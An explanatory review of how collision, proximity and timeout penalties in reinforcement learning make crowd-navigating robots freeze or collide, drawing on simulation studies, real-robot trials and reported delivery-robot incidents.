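Robots froze in crowds even before they were trained with rewards. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described what they called the freezing robot problem, in which a conventional planner judges every forward path unsafe once a scene becomes complex enough, so the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

Poor prediction may cause a robot to freeze. If a planner is unsure where each person will be in three seconds, it has to keep clear of a large area around everyone, and these areas soon cover the floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists this "uncertainty explosion" among the causes of freezing. Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty contributes little, because a planner with perfect predictions can also freeze if it ignores people's willingness to cooperate.

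For example, suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 2.5 m wide. If each person is 0.6 m wide and they are evenly spaced, they leave three gaps of 43 cm. A robot 0.6 m wide fits through none of them, so a planner that treats the predicted paths as fixed finds no way through. But people routinely make room for each other, and if each person moves 10 cm outwards, the middle gap widens to 63 cm and the robot fits.

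Later trials in real crowds supported the argument. In the 488 runs of *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, a planner that modelled cooperation did about as well as human operators at close to one person per square metre. A planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and one based on the Dynamic Window Approach failed above 0.55 people per square metre. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) notes that performance suffers well before a robot stops completely, citing a threefold drop between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. It counts a vehicle that creeps across an intersection as a milder case of the same problem.

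### What makes a learned robot too cautious

A learned robot can still end up standing in a corridor, even though it has no planner to reject every path. One possible cause is a penalty that outweighs the reward for reaching the goal. Standing still then earns the highest total reward, so more training won't help. A designer can check for this in advance by comparing the robot's likely collision risk with the threshold (G − T) / (G + C).

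A large penalty can also stop a robot from exploring early in training, so that it never becomes skilled enough to benefit from moving. To test for this, a designer can train a robot with a small penalty and then continue its training with the full one. If the robot keeps moving, the full penalty had been blocking learning rather than outweighing the reward for reaching the goal.

Simulated people who never give way may also make a robot too cautious. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* uses the invisible-robot setting so that its robot doesn't learn to force people aside. This is sensible, but a robot trained this way never sees two people move apart to let it through. It therefore learns to assume that people won't make room, which is the same assumption that made the older planners freeze.

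A small penalty doesn't guarantee that a robot will reach its goal, either. Plain SARL, whose standard collision penalty is only 0.25, reached no goals in the 2024 street tests of EB-CADRL.

### How large is too large

The clearest early test of penalty size is in *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017), which trained a simulated arm with two joints to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The reward at each step was minus the arm's distance from the target, plus 2 if the arm was within 3 cm. Each episode lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the arm collided. The paper tested four collision penalties, with three training runs of 15,000 episodes for each.

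| Collision penalty | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| 20 | Never learned to avoid the obstacle |
| 100 | Earned about as much reward as with 200 |
| 200 | Had half as many collisions as with 100 |
| 1,000 | Had fewer collisions, but stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets |

With the smallest penalty, the arm could even lose fewer points by crashing than by finishing a run. Pham and colleagues note that it sometimes hit the obstacle and so started a new episode. Some targets were out of reach, although the paper gives their coordinates in centimetres, which would put every target within reach. If the coordinates instead went up to 0.27 m, the arm could get no closer than 18 cm to the furthest targets. It would then lose at least 36 points for distance over a full run, compared with 20 for an early crash.

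The largest penalty, 1,000, probably failed because it stopped the arm from exploring. A very good run earned nearly 400 points and standing still lost a few dozen, so without discounting, moving was the better choice whenever the chance of a collision was below about 30%. A skilled arm should collide less often than that, but an arm just starting to learn wouldn't. The useful range included 100 and 200 and ended somewhere below 1,000, though these numbers don't carry over to a robot with a different goal reward.

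*OptLayer* proposes avoiding the problem with a program that replaces any unsafe movement with the nearest safe one before the arm moves. The arm can then explore without crashing, while training penalises the network for each unsafe movement it suggests. In a crowd, though, the program would need its own rule for what counts as safe, and if that rule did not account for cooperation, the freezing robot problem would return.

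A much smaller penalty worked well for a robot that searches simulated homes for objects. In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) gave the robot a reward of 10 for finding the object and subtracted 0.01 per step. They then trained a second version that also lost 0.1 for a collision, and tested both on 2,000 randomly generated robot bodies in 2,000 scenes.

| Measure | No collision penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
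|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 7.77% | 4.03% |
| Runs with no collision | 46.90% | 60.57% |
| Success rate | 67.62% | 66.33% |
| Success weighted by run length | 56.24% | 56.87% |

A penalty of 0.1, a hundredth of the goal reward, nearly halved the collision rate. The success rate fell by 1.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a test of this size. The robot had already learned how to move by imitating expert demonstrations before it started learning from rewards and penalties. Its collisions were with furniture and other household objects, and they didn't end the run. A robot that hits a person should stop and probably give up its task, so 0.1 is a poor guide to a suitable penalty for hitting people.

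Results from December 2025 suggest that the standard reward rarely makes a robot freeze, even among people who never give way. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach* compared a policy trained on that reward, a policy trained on the same reward plus a penalty for jerky paths, and two planners with hand-written rules. Each result is an average over ten sets of 500 scenes.

| Steering method | Training crowd | Collisions, 5 people | Timeouts, 5 people | Collisions, 20 people | Timeouts, 20 people |
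|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force planner | None | 1.4% | 38.8% | 16.5% | 69.1% |
| ORCA | None | 4.3% | 0% | 21.8% | 3.8% |
| Standard reward | 5 people | 6.6% | 0.5% | 31.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard reward | 20 people | 3.7% | 0% | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| With smoothness penalty | 5 people | 3.0% | 0% | 24.7% | 4.8% |
| With smoothness penalty | 20 people | 2.4% | 0% | 9.8% | 0% |

The learned robots' main failure was hitting people. With the same standard reward, training among 20 people instead of five cut collisions in the dense scene from 31.2% to 12.9% and also reduced timeouts. A designer whose robot collides too often in crowds may therefore gain more by training it in a denser crowd than by raising the penalty.

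### Penalising timeouts

The most direct way to keep a robot from waiting too long is to penalise it when time runs out. TASC, the service-robot system from November 2026, penalises a timeout as heavily as a collision. Malmir and colleagues think its rare timeouts and its frequent collisions in larger crowds probably come from the same incentives. They say a temporary stop is a safer failure than a collision among real people, and that nobody should treat the low timeout rate as a target for deployment.

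The timeout penalty may matter less than it seems, because TASC discounts future rewards steeply. Its discount factor of 0.995 applies 60 times a second, which comes to about 0.74 per second. At the start of a 20-second run, a timeout penalty of 50 is worth about 0.12. The robot's inputs also don't include a clock, so it can't detect when time is about to run out.

Discounting alone gives the robot a strong incentive not to wait. Suppose the goal is five seconds away and a collision would happen halfway there. If only the 50 points gained for reaching the goal and the 50 lost for a collision count, the robot should accept a 22% chance of hitting someone to avoid a four-second wait, even with no timeout penalty. TASC also rewards progress, forward speed and facing the goal while moving, which together add up to 1.65 points per second. Malmir and colleagues didn't test other timeout penalties,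 but reducing the timeout penalty alone probably wouldn't make the robot wait much more.

Waiting is even less attractive because the simulated people steer around the robot if they see it but don't slow down for it. In runs with ten pedestrians, the robot was moving at less than 0.2 m/s in 38% of the collisions, and the person was approaching faster than the robot in 78%. Malmir and colleagues then gave the trained policy a rule that stopped the robot whenever the time to collision fell below a threshold.

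| Stop when time to collision is below | Collisions, 5 people | Timeouts, 5 people | Collisions, 10 people | Timeouts, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.5% | 0.3% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 s | 3.8% | 0.3% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 s | 4.1% | 0.4% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 s | 5.2% | 0.7% | 25.2% | 4.1% |
| 2.0 s | 5.7% | 2.4% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

Stopping late helped slightly, but stopping early nearly doubled the collision rate in the larger crowd because people walked into the stationary robot. In this simulator, a robot that learned to wait would collide more, whatever the size of the penalties. In a real lobby, most people would presumably walk around a stationary robot.

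A strong incentive to move didn't prevent every kind of freezing either. Malmir and colleagues trained eight policies to test time to collision. All eight moved normally with at least one person present, but six stood still when the room was empty, a failure that would not have shown up in success rates measured only in crowds.

### Weaker proximity penalties in denser crowds

Proximity penalties are often summed over everyone nearby. A robot that passes ten people at a given distance therefore receives ten times the penalty of a robot that passes one, while the reward for reaching the goal stays the same. In a dense enough crowd, the total penalty can outweigh that reward on every route.

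In March 2026, *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* proposed shrinking the penalty as the crowd gets denser. The method adds up a closeness penalty for each person, which is steep in an inner zone and gentler further out. It then multiplies the sum by a factor that falls as the number of people near the robot rises. The reward depends on how the scaled sum changes from one step to the next.

The robot trained with 11 to 16 people in a 3 m by 3 m square, and the tests used up to 21, or 2.3 per square metre. To see what the scaling contributed, the researchers compared three rewards, all with a collision penalty, using the same network and inputs. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without touching anyone, averaged over five random seeds with 100 runs each.

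| Reward | 11 people | 15 people | 19 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No closeness term | 95.8% | 95.6% | 88.0% | 79.6% |
| Closeness term, unscaled | 97.8% | 93.2% | 90.8% | 80.4% |
| Closeness term, scaled | 96.2% | 94.8% | 93.6% | 86.4% |

Scaling the closeness term made no clear difference at the crowd densities the robot had trained with. With 21 people, results were six points higher with the scaled term than with the unscaled one, but results with the unscaled term varied by about seven points between seeds, so the gain is plausible but uncertain. In the densest crowd, the unscaled term did hardly better than no closeness term.

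This comparison doesn't show that scaling prevents freezing, because it counts only collision-free arrivals. The full system was stationary for less than 1% of the time, but that figure doesn't cover the other two versions. The full system reached its goal in more than 99% of the densest runs, including about 13% in which it touched someone on the way.

Scaling also gives each person less protection in a crowd than they would have alone. If the factor were one divided by the number of people nearby, moving closer to one person in a group of ten would bring only a tenth of the penalty. That might be acceptable if people in crowds mind closeness less, but the comfort experiments tested mostly empty corridors. A designer could scale only the comfort part of the reward and leave the collision penalty unchanged, as this system does.

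### Continuing after a collision

Most simulators end a run at the first collision, so a robot early in its training rarely gets past a difficult spot. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the robot the usual penalty of 10 after a collision but let it try again in the same scene. The scene resets only when the robot reaches its goal, time runs out or the robot has collided a set number of times.

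Letting a run continue after a collision could easily teach the robot that bumping into things is acceptable, because it could lose 10 for a collision and then gain 10 for reaching the goal. The training program therefore treats each collision as the end of the run when it calculates future rewards, so later rewards can't make up for the penalty. It also leaves out the first collision-free step after each collision. The penalty keeps its full effect, and the robot gets more practice in difficult places. This method remedies lost exploration, but it wouldn't help if the penalty really did outweigh the goal.

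With an allowance of two collisions, the robot reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than with immediate resets. After 50,000 steps, its success rate was 96% in the training scene and 80% in a new one, compared with 93% and 74% with immediate resets. These figures are averages over ten training runs. An allowance of 50 collisions was worse than immediate resets throughout training, apparently because the robot kept hitting the same obstacle and filled its memory with near-identical failures. Ignoring repeated collisions from almost the same heading removed most of the sensitivity to the size of the allowance.

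In a trial on a real wheeled robot, the policy trained with immediate resets got stuck near a narrow passage that the other policy drove through. This illustrates excessive caution well, but it is only one example. All the training was among obstacles rather than crowds. In a crowd, a person will have moved by the second attempt, so the robot would face a new problem instead of retrying the old one as it can with a wall. The method should still give the robot more experience in crowded places, but that needs testing.

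### Asking people to move

A robot that can't find a gap could ask people nearby to make room. *L2B* (2020) gives a simulated robot a beep for this purpose, with a reward meant to strike a balance between waiting too passively and beeping too often.

The right penalty for asking depends on how much time it saves. With a goal reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a goal eight seconds away is worth 0.43. Waiting four seconds for the crowd to clear reduces that to 0.28. The robot should beep if the penalty is below the difference, 0.15, assuming beeping works at once. With a smaller penalty it would beep to save even a second or two, and with a much larger one it would hardly ever beep.

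This remedy deals directly with the cooperation that Trautman and Krause thought planners were missing. *L2B* gives the robot a new action as well as a new reward, so it is harder to tell how much the reward itself contributes. A robot that can clear its own path should freeze less even with a badly chosen penalty. The method also burdens people whom the simulator can't represent well, such as patients who can't step aside quickly or staff who start ignoring repeated beeps. *Frozone* (2020) tries to reduce freezing without asking people to move, by predicting where pedestrians are likely to block the robot and steering away early. It is intended for crowds of up to one person per square metre. The paper acknowledges that, beyond some density, a robot can hardly avoid freezing completely without people's cooperation.

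### How a cost limit works

All of these methods still leave the designer to choose the size of a penalty. With a cost limit, the designer instead states how much of some safety cost is acceptable in an average run, and training adjusts the weight on that cost. The weight is called a multiplier, written λ (lambda). Training repeats the following steps:

1. The robot completes a batch of runs with its current policy, and the program calculates the average cost per run, J.
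2. The program compares J with the limit, δ (delta). It changes the multiplier to λ + η(J − δ), or to zero if the result would be negative. The number η (eta) sets how fast the multiplier changes.
3. The program adjusts the policy towards movements that bring more reward and less cost, with the cost counted λ times.

Suppose the limit is 3.6, η is 0.1 and the multiplier starts at zero. If the first batch has an average cost of 8.6, the multiplier rises by 0.5. The robot then becomes more careful and the average cost falls to 5.6, which is still above the limit, so the multiplier rises by another 0.2, to 0.7. If the next batch averages 3.1, the multiplier falls to 0.65. Ideally, it settles at the value where the average cost equals the limit.

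This can reduce excessive caution in two ways. If the multiplier starts low, an untrained robot can explore before the weight on safety grows, much as Knox and colleagues recommended for penalties. When the robot is more careful than the limit requires, the multiplier falls, so the task reward counts for more.

Under the same mechanism, the robot gains little by being safer than the limit. If it meets the limit easily, the multiplier drops to zero and reducing the cost further brings no benefit. But if the limit were so strict that no moving robot could meet it in a dense crowd, the multiplier would keep rising until the task reward hardly mattered, and the robot would probably freeze.

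With a cost limit, the designer doesn't have to guess the penalty weight, but the robot can't learn any behaviour that a fixed penalty couldn't also produce. Once the multiplier settles, the robot is in effect training with a fixed weight, so a designer who had chosen that weight from the start should get much the same policy.

### Following one person through a crowd

In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (August 2026), Gong, Yao and colleagues directly compared cost limits with fixed weights. Their robot had to follow one person through a room of up to 20 m by 20 m with 39 other people and some obstacles. A run failed if the robot hit anything or fell more than 5 m behind. The robot received a reward or penalty only for success, a collision or losing the person. It incurred separate costs for following too far behind, coming too close to other people and coming too close to obstacles.

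The cost for being close to people depends on how predictable they are. The program draws a safety zone around each person's current position and more zones around their predicted positions. The zones around predicted positions grow when its recent predictions have been wrong and shrink when they have been right. The cost at each step is proportional to the robot's deepest intrusion into any zone.

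The fixed-weight version used the same network and safety zones but subtracted the costs from the reward using weights fixed in advance. Gong and colleagues tried three settings of each version and tested each setting in 1,250 runs.

| Setting | Runs with a human collision | Runs that lost the person | Average following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits: following 4.0, human safety 3.2 | 8.80% | 10.08% | 2.54 m |
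| Limits: following 3.6, human safety 3.6 | 10.72% | 5.76% | 2.35 m |
| Limits: following 3.2, human safety 4.0 | 14.24% | 3.20% | 2.23 m |
| Weights: equal | 12.88% | 8.08% | 2.26 m |
| Weights: human safety doubled | 12.80% | 7.68% | 2.28 m |
| Weights: following doubled | 15.44% | 8.72% | 2.26 m |

Changing the limits moved the robot's behaviour in the intended direction each time. The strictest safety limit brought the fewest human collisions, but the robot lost the person three times as often as with the loosest. The middle setting had the highest success rate, 78.1%. By contrast, doubling the weight on human safety reduced human collisions by 0.08 percentage points, or one run in 1,250. Doubling the weight on following the person didn't bring the robot any closer to them and increased collisions.

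The results support limits for this task, but Gong and colleagues go too far in concluding that limits give designers a direct and verifiable control that reward weights "fundamentally cannot offer". The comparison was uneven, because each change of limits tightened one limit and loosened the other, while each change of weights affected only one weight. Doubling the safety weight and halving the following weight would have been a closer match. Two doublings are also weak evidence about the whole range of weights. If the weighted penalty was small compared with the collision penalty, doubling it would barely matter, but multiplying it by ten might.

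Changing the penalty weights has had clear effects in other experiments. Doubling the arm's collision penalty from 100 to 200 halved its collisions, and Soualhi and colleagues found that a larger closeness weight steadily increased their robot's distance from people. Following is also an unusual task because a robot that waits may lose the person, whereas a delivery robot can wait ten seconds for a corridor to clear and still reach its goal. A fairer test would try many limits and many weights on several tasks, and check whether either method gives fewer collisions at the same success rate.

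The limits are also less directly meaningful than Gong and colleagues suggest. A limit of 3.2 applies to the total intrusion into safety zones over a run, so nobody could have predicted that it would lead to collisions with people in 8.8% of runs. A designer who wants a 1% collision rate still has to find the right limit by trial and error.

A cost limit also applies only during training. When Gong and colleagues tested the robot in crowds unlike those it had trained with, nothing adjusted the multiplier to keep the cost within the limit.

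| Test crowd | Human collisions, fixed weights | Human collisions, cost limits | Person lost, fixed weights | Person lost, cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow corridor | 15.12% | 8.48% | 0.32% | 1.60% |
| 15% of people rushing | 23.04% | 19.36% | 3.04% | 6.72% |
| Social force pedestrians | 21.68% | 20.08% | 4.88% | 2.00% |
| People walking in groups | 39.20% | 32.64% | 4.80% | 7.68% |

The policy trained with limits had fewer collisions with people in all four crowds, but among groups it still hit someone in almost a third of runs. It also lost the person more often in three of the four crowds.

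The researchers then put the policy on a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner, and the robot completed seven of ten runs among moving pedestrians and fixed obstacles. They attribute the three failures to missed detections, inaccurate obstacle boundaries and a person who walked faster than the robot could drive. They didn't test the fixed-weight policy on the robot, so the trial doesn't show whether the advantage of cost limits carries over from simulation.

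## Real-robot trials and records from robots in public places

Researchers can test a penalty over thousands of simulated runs, but trials with real robots usually have a few dozen runs at most, and hardly any vary only the penalty. Companies run robots in public on a much larger scale, but they rarely disclose whether or how those robots learned to move.

### Learned policies among real people

The early trials were meant to show that a learned policy could work on a real robot. In 2017 Chen and colleagues drove a robot at walking speed among many pedestrians. Two years later Everett and colleagues put a policy on a ground robot with cheap sensors, to test whether it worked with imperfect sensing and with people who behaved unlike any simulated pedestrian. These demonstrations don't provide a contact rate.

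Some trials from 2026 still have few runs or lack counts. Van Der Meer and colleagues ran their policy on two wheeled robots, after further training in simulation to suit each robot's sensor, but they don't report the number of runs or contacts. One robot had only a depth camera, which covered about 60° ahead, out to 4 m. A robot with that view can't detect a person beside it, so a proximity penalty can do little to protect that person. The leg-sensing robot's trial among five or six people also lacks counts, and the person-following robot made only ten runs.

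*Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a robot that accompanies a walking person. Three people walked with the robot outdoors at average speeds of 0.75, 1.2 and 1.7 m/s, with pedestrians and runners around them. The speed test measured how accurately the robot kept its position relative to its companion, not how close it came to passers-by.

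*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) reports a larger trial. Its policy trained among pedestrians whose movements were replayed exactly from 25 walking-tour videos, so they did not react to the robot. The reward was +5 for reaching the goal, −5 for colliding with a pedestrian or impassable ground, and +0.5 for each metre of progress.

The researchers then put the policy on a four-legged robot, which had to travel 8 to 10 m through scripted encounters with people. A trial failed if the robot hit an obstacle or came within 0.3 m of anyone. The policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. A second policy, trained with pedestrians steered by a neural network, succeeded in 15, and a conventional planner in 8. In the first policy's one failure, the robot could not get out of someone's way in time because its speed was limited to 0.5 m/s.

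With one failure in 20 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as one in four. A gap as large as the one between 19 and 15 successes would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The two learned policies also had the same reward, so the experiment compares simulated pedestrians, not penalties.

The same paper tested a proximity penalty, but only in simulation. The penalty was 0.1 per step within 45 cm of a person and shrank to zero at 1.2 m. Adding it cut the success rate from 91.4% to 85.0% and raised collisions with pedestrians from 4.4% to 11.5%. The robot even spent more time within 1.2 m of people, 0.42 seconds per run instead of 0.19. The reason is unclear. The penalty doesn't look excessive, since at ten steps a second it was at most 1 per second, compared with 5 for a collision. An unlucky training run is one possible explanation.

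### Two versions on the same robot

*SACSoN* (2023) came close to directly comparing penalties. The researchers trained policies with and without social terms in the training objective, then ran fifteen experiments across three real environments. People walked around the robot without knowing which policy was steering it, and afterwards rated its behaviour from 0 to 4 on four questions. If the robot hit a pedestrian, the researchers asked that person to move away and let the robot continue. Fifteen experiments may be enough to compare ratings, since every participant provides some, but far too few to compare contact rates, because contact is rare.

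*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hand-written reward with one learned from people's judgements. Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about images from a robot's camera, such as whether the robot could turn left and whether it was in immediate danger. Most of the recordings showed successful driving, so the researchers added about 100 short clips that would have ended in a collision or other unsafe behaviour if the robot had carried on. On a real wheeled robot, the method's success rate was at least 33.3% higher than that of other vision-based methods.

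Those methods differ from HALO in more than their rewards, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone. HALO also uses the answers only to rank possible movements in each scene. The ranking shows that people prefer the robot to slow down rather than drive on, but it doesn't measure how much worse it is to hit a child than a bin.

The clearest before-and-after result on real pavements comes from a method that uses no reward. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to imitate human operators, then tuned it on cases where a person had taken over from the robot, making the person's correction more likely and the robot's original choice less likely. The researchers tested the policies on 16 routes totalling about 2.8 km. Tuning reduced takeovers per distance travelled by 52%, and the share of the distance driven under human control fell from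 2.0% to 1.2%.

Operators took over when the robot approached a pedestrian or an obstacle, or drifted off the walkable surface. The takeover rate counts all three, so it doesn't show how much the robot's behaviour around people improved. The rate also depends on how nervous the operator is. Because the operator's job was to prevent collisions, He and colleagues don't use collision rates for these trials.

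### The guide dog Milo

*Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (Golemo, Moniz and colleagues, July 2026) presents a four-legged robot that leads a blind or partially sighted person by a handle. Its reward function subtracts 4 if the robot or its user touches a wall, 3 for a pedestrian, 2 for an obstacle and 0.1 for leaving the path. It adds 2 per step for keeping to the target speed of 0.9 m/s, so one step of contact with a pedestrian cancels the reward for a step and a half at that speed.

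This order doesn't match the likely harm to other people, because touching a wall carries a larger penalty than walking into someone. A large wall penalty may be justified because leading a blind person into a wall is a serious failure, but the pedestrian penalty also covers the user's collisions. Golemo and colleagues chose all the values by trial and error, based on how well the simulated robot kept moving without collisions.

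The reward also discourages closeness, using two circles centred midway between the robot and its user. The robot loses up to 2 per step as people and objects fill the inner circle (0.6 m radius) and earns up to 1 for keeping the outer circle (1.2 m radius) empty. If a pedestrian is a disc of 0.3 m radius entirely inside both circles, they fill a quarter of the inner circle and a sixteenth of the outer one. That reduces the reward by about 0.56 per step, roughly a fifth of the penalty for touching them. Golemo and colleagues report that policies were more aggressive and dangerous with smaller circles and more "skittish" with larger ones, but they don't give measurements.

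The real tests had very few runs. On a winding wooden bridge, the learned policy kept the user on the path in all three runs, but the robot had two collisions at higher speeds and the researchers had to step in. A conventional controller led the user off the path in all three runs. In a tight turn around a rubbish bin and a planter, the conventional controller led the user into the bin every time. The learned policy protected the user, but the robot touched the planter in two of three runs.

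Golemo and colleagues had also planned to measure distances and collisions while two colleagues walked towards the robot in a corridor. They dropped this test because they couldn't repeat the encounters consistently. In informal runs, the robot avoided people coming towards it but sometimes sidestepped when someone overtook it. It was also too cautious in crowds, where people often came up to it out of curiosity.

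This caution may not come from the proximity terms alone, because a separate program also limits the robot's movements. It uses the laser scanner to slow the robot as it nears an obstacle and stop it at a critical distance, whichever controller is steering. If the robot hesitates in a crowd, the cause could be the reward, the stopping program or the training simulator, where pedestrians walk along the path at a fixed speed and never approach the robot out of curiosity. The four-legged robot trained on internet videos also had a separate collision monitor. Running each policy with and without its stopping program would help to separate these causes, but switching off a safety system among real people is hard to justify.

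### Qolo in the streets of Lausanne

*Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation* (Paez-Granados, He and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed record of contacts, from a robot that followed hand-written rules. The researchers drove Qolo, the mobility robot from the Swiss crash tests, through ordinary crowds in Lausanne with a rider on board. They compared two automatic controllers with a mode in which the rider and a controller shared the steering. The trials show how often a robot designed to avoid people still touches them, but they can't show the effect of a penalty because none of the controllers learned from a reward.

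The team recorded 95 trials in a street near a farmers' market and 15 at a Christmas market, where there was nearly one person per square metre. Over about 5.5 km in total, the robot Qolo made contact seven times, or roughly once every 800 m, always with its front bumper. In five cases the rider or a supervisor pressed the emergency stop. In the other two, the bumper touched a pedestrian's shopping trolley with a force below 45 N, and the pedestrian didn't notice.

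Paez-Granados and colleagues identified probable causes for five of the contacts. In two, the robot couldn't accelerate as quickly as the pedestrian; in one, it couldn't move sideways; and in two, its sensors missed someone standing very close to another obstacle. A different penalty wouldn't remove these limitations, but it might teach a robot to leave a larger safety margin to allow for them.

The team also counted a near miss whenever a person entered the controller's boundary around the robot. The table covers 48 trials with shared steering, grouped by crowd density.

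| Crowd density | Trials | Average closest distance | Near misses per trial | Contacts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 1.44 m | 2.9 | 0 |
| Medium | 20 | 0.96 m | 13.2 | 3 |
| High | 13 | 0.85 m | 12.1 | 0 |

In total, there were about 460 near misses and three contacts. The densest crowds had almost as many near misses per trial as the medium ones but no contacts. Near misses may be less dangerous in a steady flow of people, or the difference may be luck, since at the medium-density ratio of contacts to near misses, the 13 dense trials would have produced only about two contacts.

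If a new penalty halved the rate of seven contacts in 110 trials, researchers would need about 700 trials with each penalty to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it halved the number of near misses in dense crowds, about 30 trials with each would be enough. Near misses are therefore a much more practical measure, provided that reducing them also reduces contacts, but three contacts are too few to establish that.

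Paez-Granados and colleagues also argue that stopping is not always safe, because pedestrians don't expect a robot to freeze in front of them and may stumble over it. Qolo's controllers were therefore designed to limit the contact force and slide past the person. The trials didn't really test this design, because someone pressed the emergency stop in every contact with significant force.

### Collisions and blocked paths

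A collision in West Hollywood, California, on 12 September 2025 illustrates the danger of a sudden stop. Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter along the pavement when he met a Serve Robotics delivery robot. According to KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), Chaney said that the robot kept blocking him, cut him off and stopped, so his scooter hit the back of it. He said that it then reversed into him. Serve said that the robot stopped after trying to give way, according to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025).

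Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reported that the company described a full stop near a pedestrian as the robot's fail-safe state. The company promised improvements in response to the collision. Chaney, the man in the collision, said his chair had been malfunctioning ever since.

In a simulator, this would probably count as a collision with a stationary robot. A penalty based on the robot's own speed would be at its minimum, and the fault-based reward of Vaglio and colleagues would apply only its light penalty for passive contact. If Chaney's account is right, the real fault came earlier, when the robot repeatedly got in his way, and neither penalty would account for that. Malmir and colleagues found that stopping early in a busy crowd led to more collisions in simulation too.

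Another case raises the question of what a robot should do after contact. In September 2023, a Starship Technologies robot at Arizona State University knocked a parking attendant to the ground. According to a police report described in 404 Media's *Delivery robot knocked over pedestrian company offered promo codes to apologize*, the robot had abruptly changed direction. It began to drive away, then reversed towards the woman while she was still on the ground. She had sued the company by July 2026, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026).

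It is unclear whether a learned policy or a written rule made the robot reverse. But a policy trained in a simulator that ends every run at the first contact gets no practice at dealing with a person who has fallen over, however large the collision penalty is.

In the incident with the most injuries, the robot didn't hit anyone. At about 6 pm on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot making deliveries for Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

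The transport company said the robot had left the scene. Starship disputed this, according to the case database The Machine Record (*A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*). Starship said the robot had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. It blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

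The bus hit the robot, so a collision penalty would have applied. If the driver had stopped just short of the robot, the passengers could still have fallen, but the collision penalty would have been zero. The simulators used to train most learned policies don't include buses or the passengers standing in them.

In Chicago, delivery robots crashed into bus shelters. Serve then updated its software to slow its robots near shelters, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. One researcher interviewed suggested using sound to detect the glass, because sound doesn't pass through it. A robot can't learn to avoid a glass wall that its sensors can't detect, however large the penalty for hitting it.

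Robots can also obstruct people without touching anyone. On 31 August 2026, several Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement as they left their station for the day. The company apologised and blamed a deployment error that made the robots all change route at once, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A timeout penalty discourages a single robot from standing still, but it doesn't teach a fleet to leave room for pedestrians.

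The changes in these cases were lower speeds near shelters and a route that avoids a junction. A company can make both without retraining anything. They may well be the right changes, but a later fall in collisions would then be little evidence about the effect of the reward. Human monitors also make the record harder to interpret, because they can step in when a robot gets into difficulty. A robot that would have stood still for ten minutes may therefore appear to have only paused.

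### What gets reported

Most light contacts probably leave no official trace. In spring 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* reported that a delivery robot had bumped Li Gordon-Washington from behind on a street corner. She tried to report it, but nobody she called seemed to know which government agency, if any, was responsible for recording such complaints. A less persistent person would have given up, and the pedestrians who didn't notice the two Qolo contacts couldn't have complained at all.

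Serious cases are more likely to become public, but often through lawyers. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also mentions a New Jersey cyclist who planned to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company after a delivery robot allegedly struck him. An allegation made before a lawsuit is weak evidence of what happened, and a settlement may keep the details private.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the main safety standard for service robots, sets requirements for designing personal care robots, including machines that carry people, and for checking that they are safe. It does not provide an incident-reporting scheme for cities or operators. A 2021 paper by Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard identifies gaps in the standard for robots in public spaces and calls for a new standard.

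Reporting duties depend largely on local rules and permits. Chicago's council approved a pilot programme for delivery robots in 2022, but approval to operate doesn't by itself create a public record of collisions. The company statements about the incidents described here each explain a single event, and none gives a number of near misses.

The records also omit how far the robots travelled. Ten collisions a year would be a good record for a fleet that covers a million kilometres but a terrible one for a fleet that covers only a hundred. Even with a complete list of collisions, nobody can compare two companies, or the same company before and after a software update, without knowing the distance the robots travelled and the number of people they passed.

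The known cases also come from pavements, crossings and a parking garage, so they are a poor guide to hospitals and shops, where robots meet patients with walking frames and children who run out from behind shelves.
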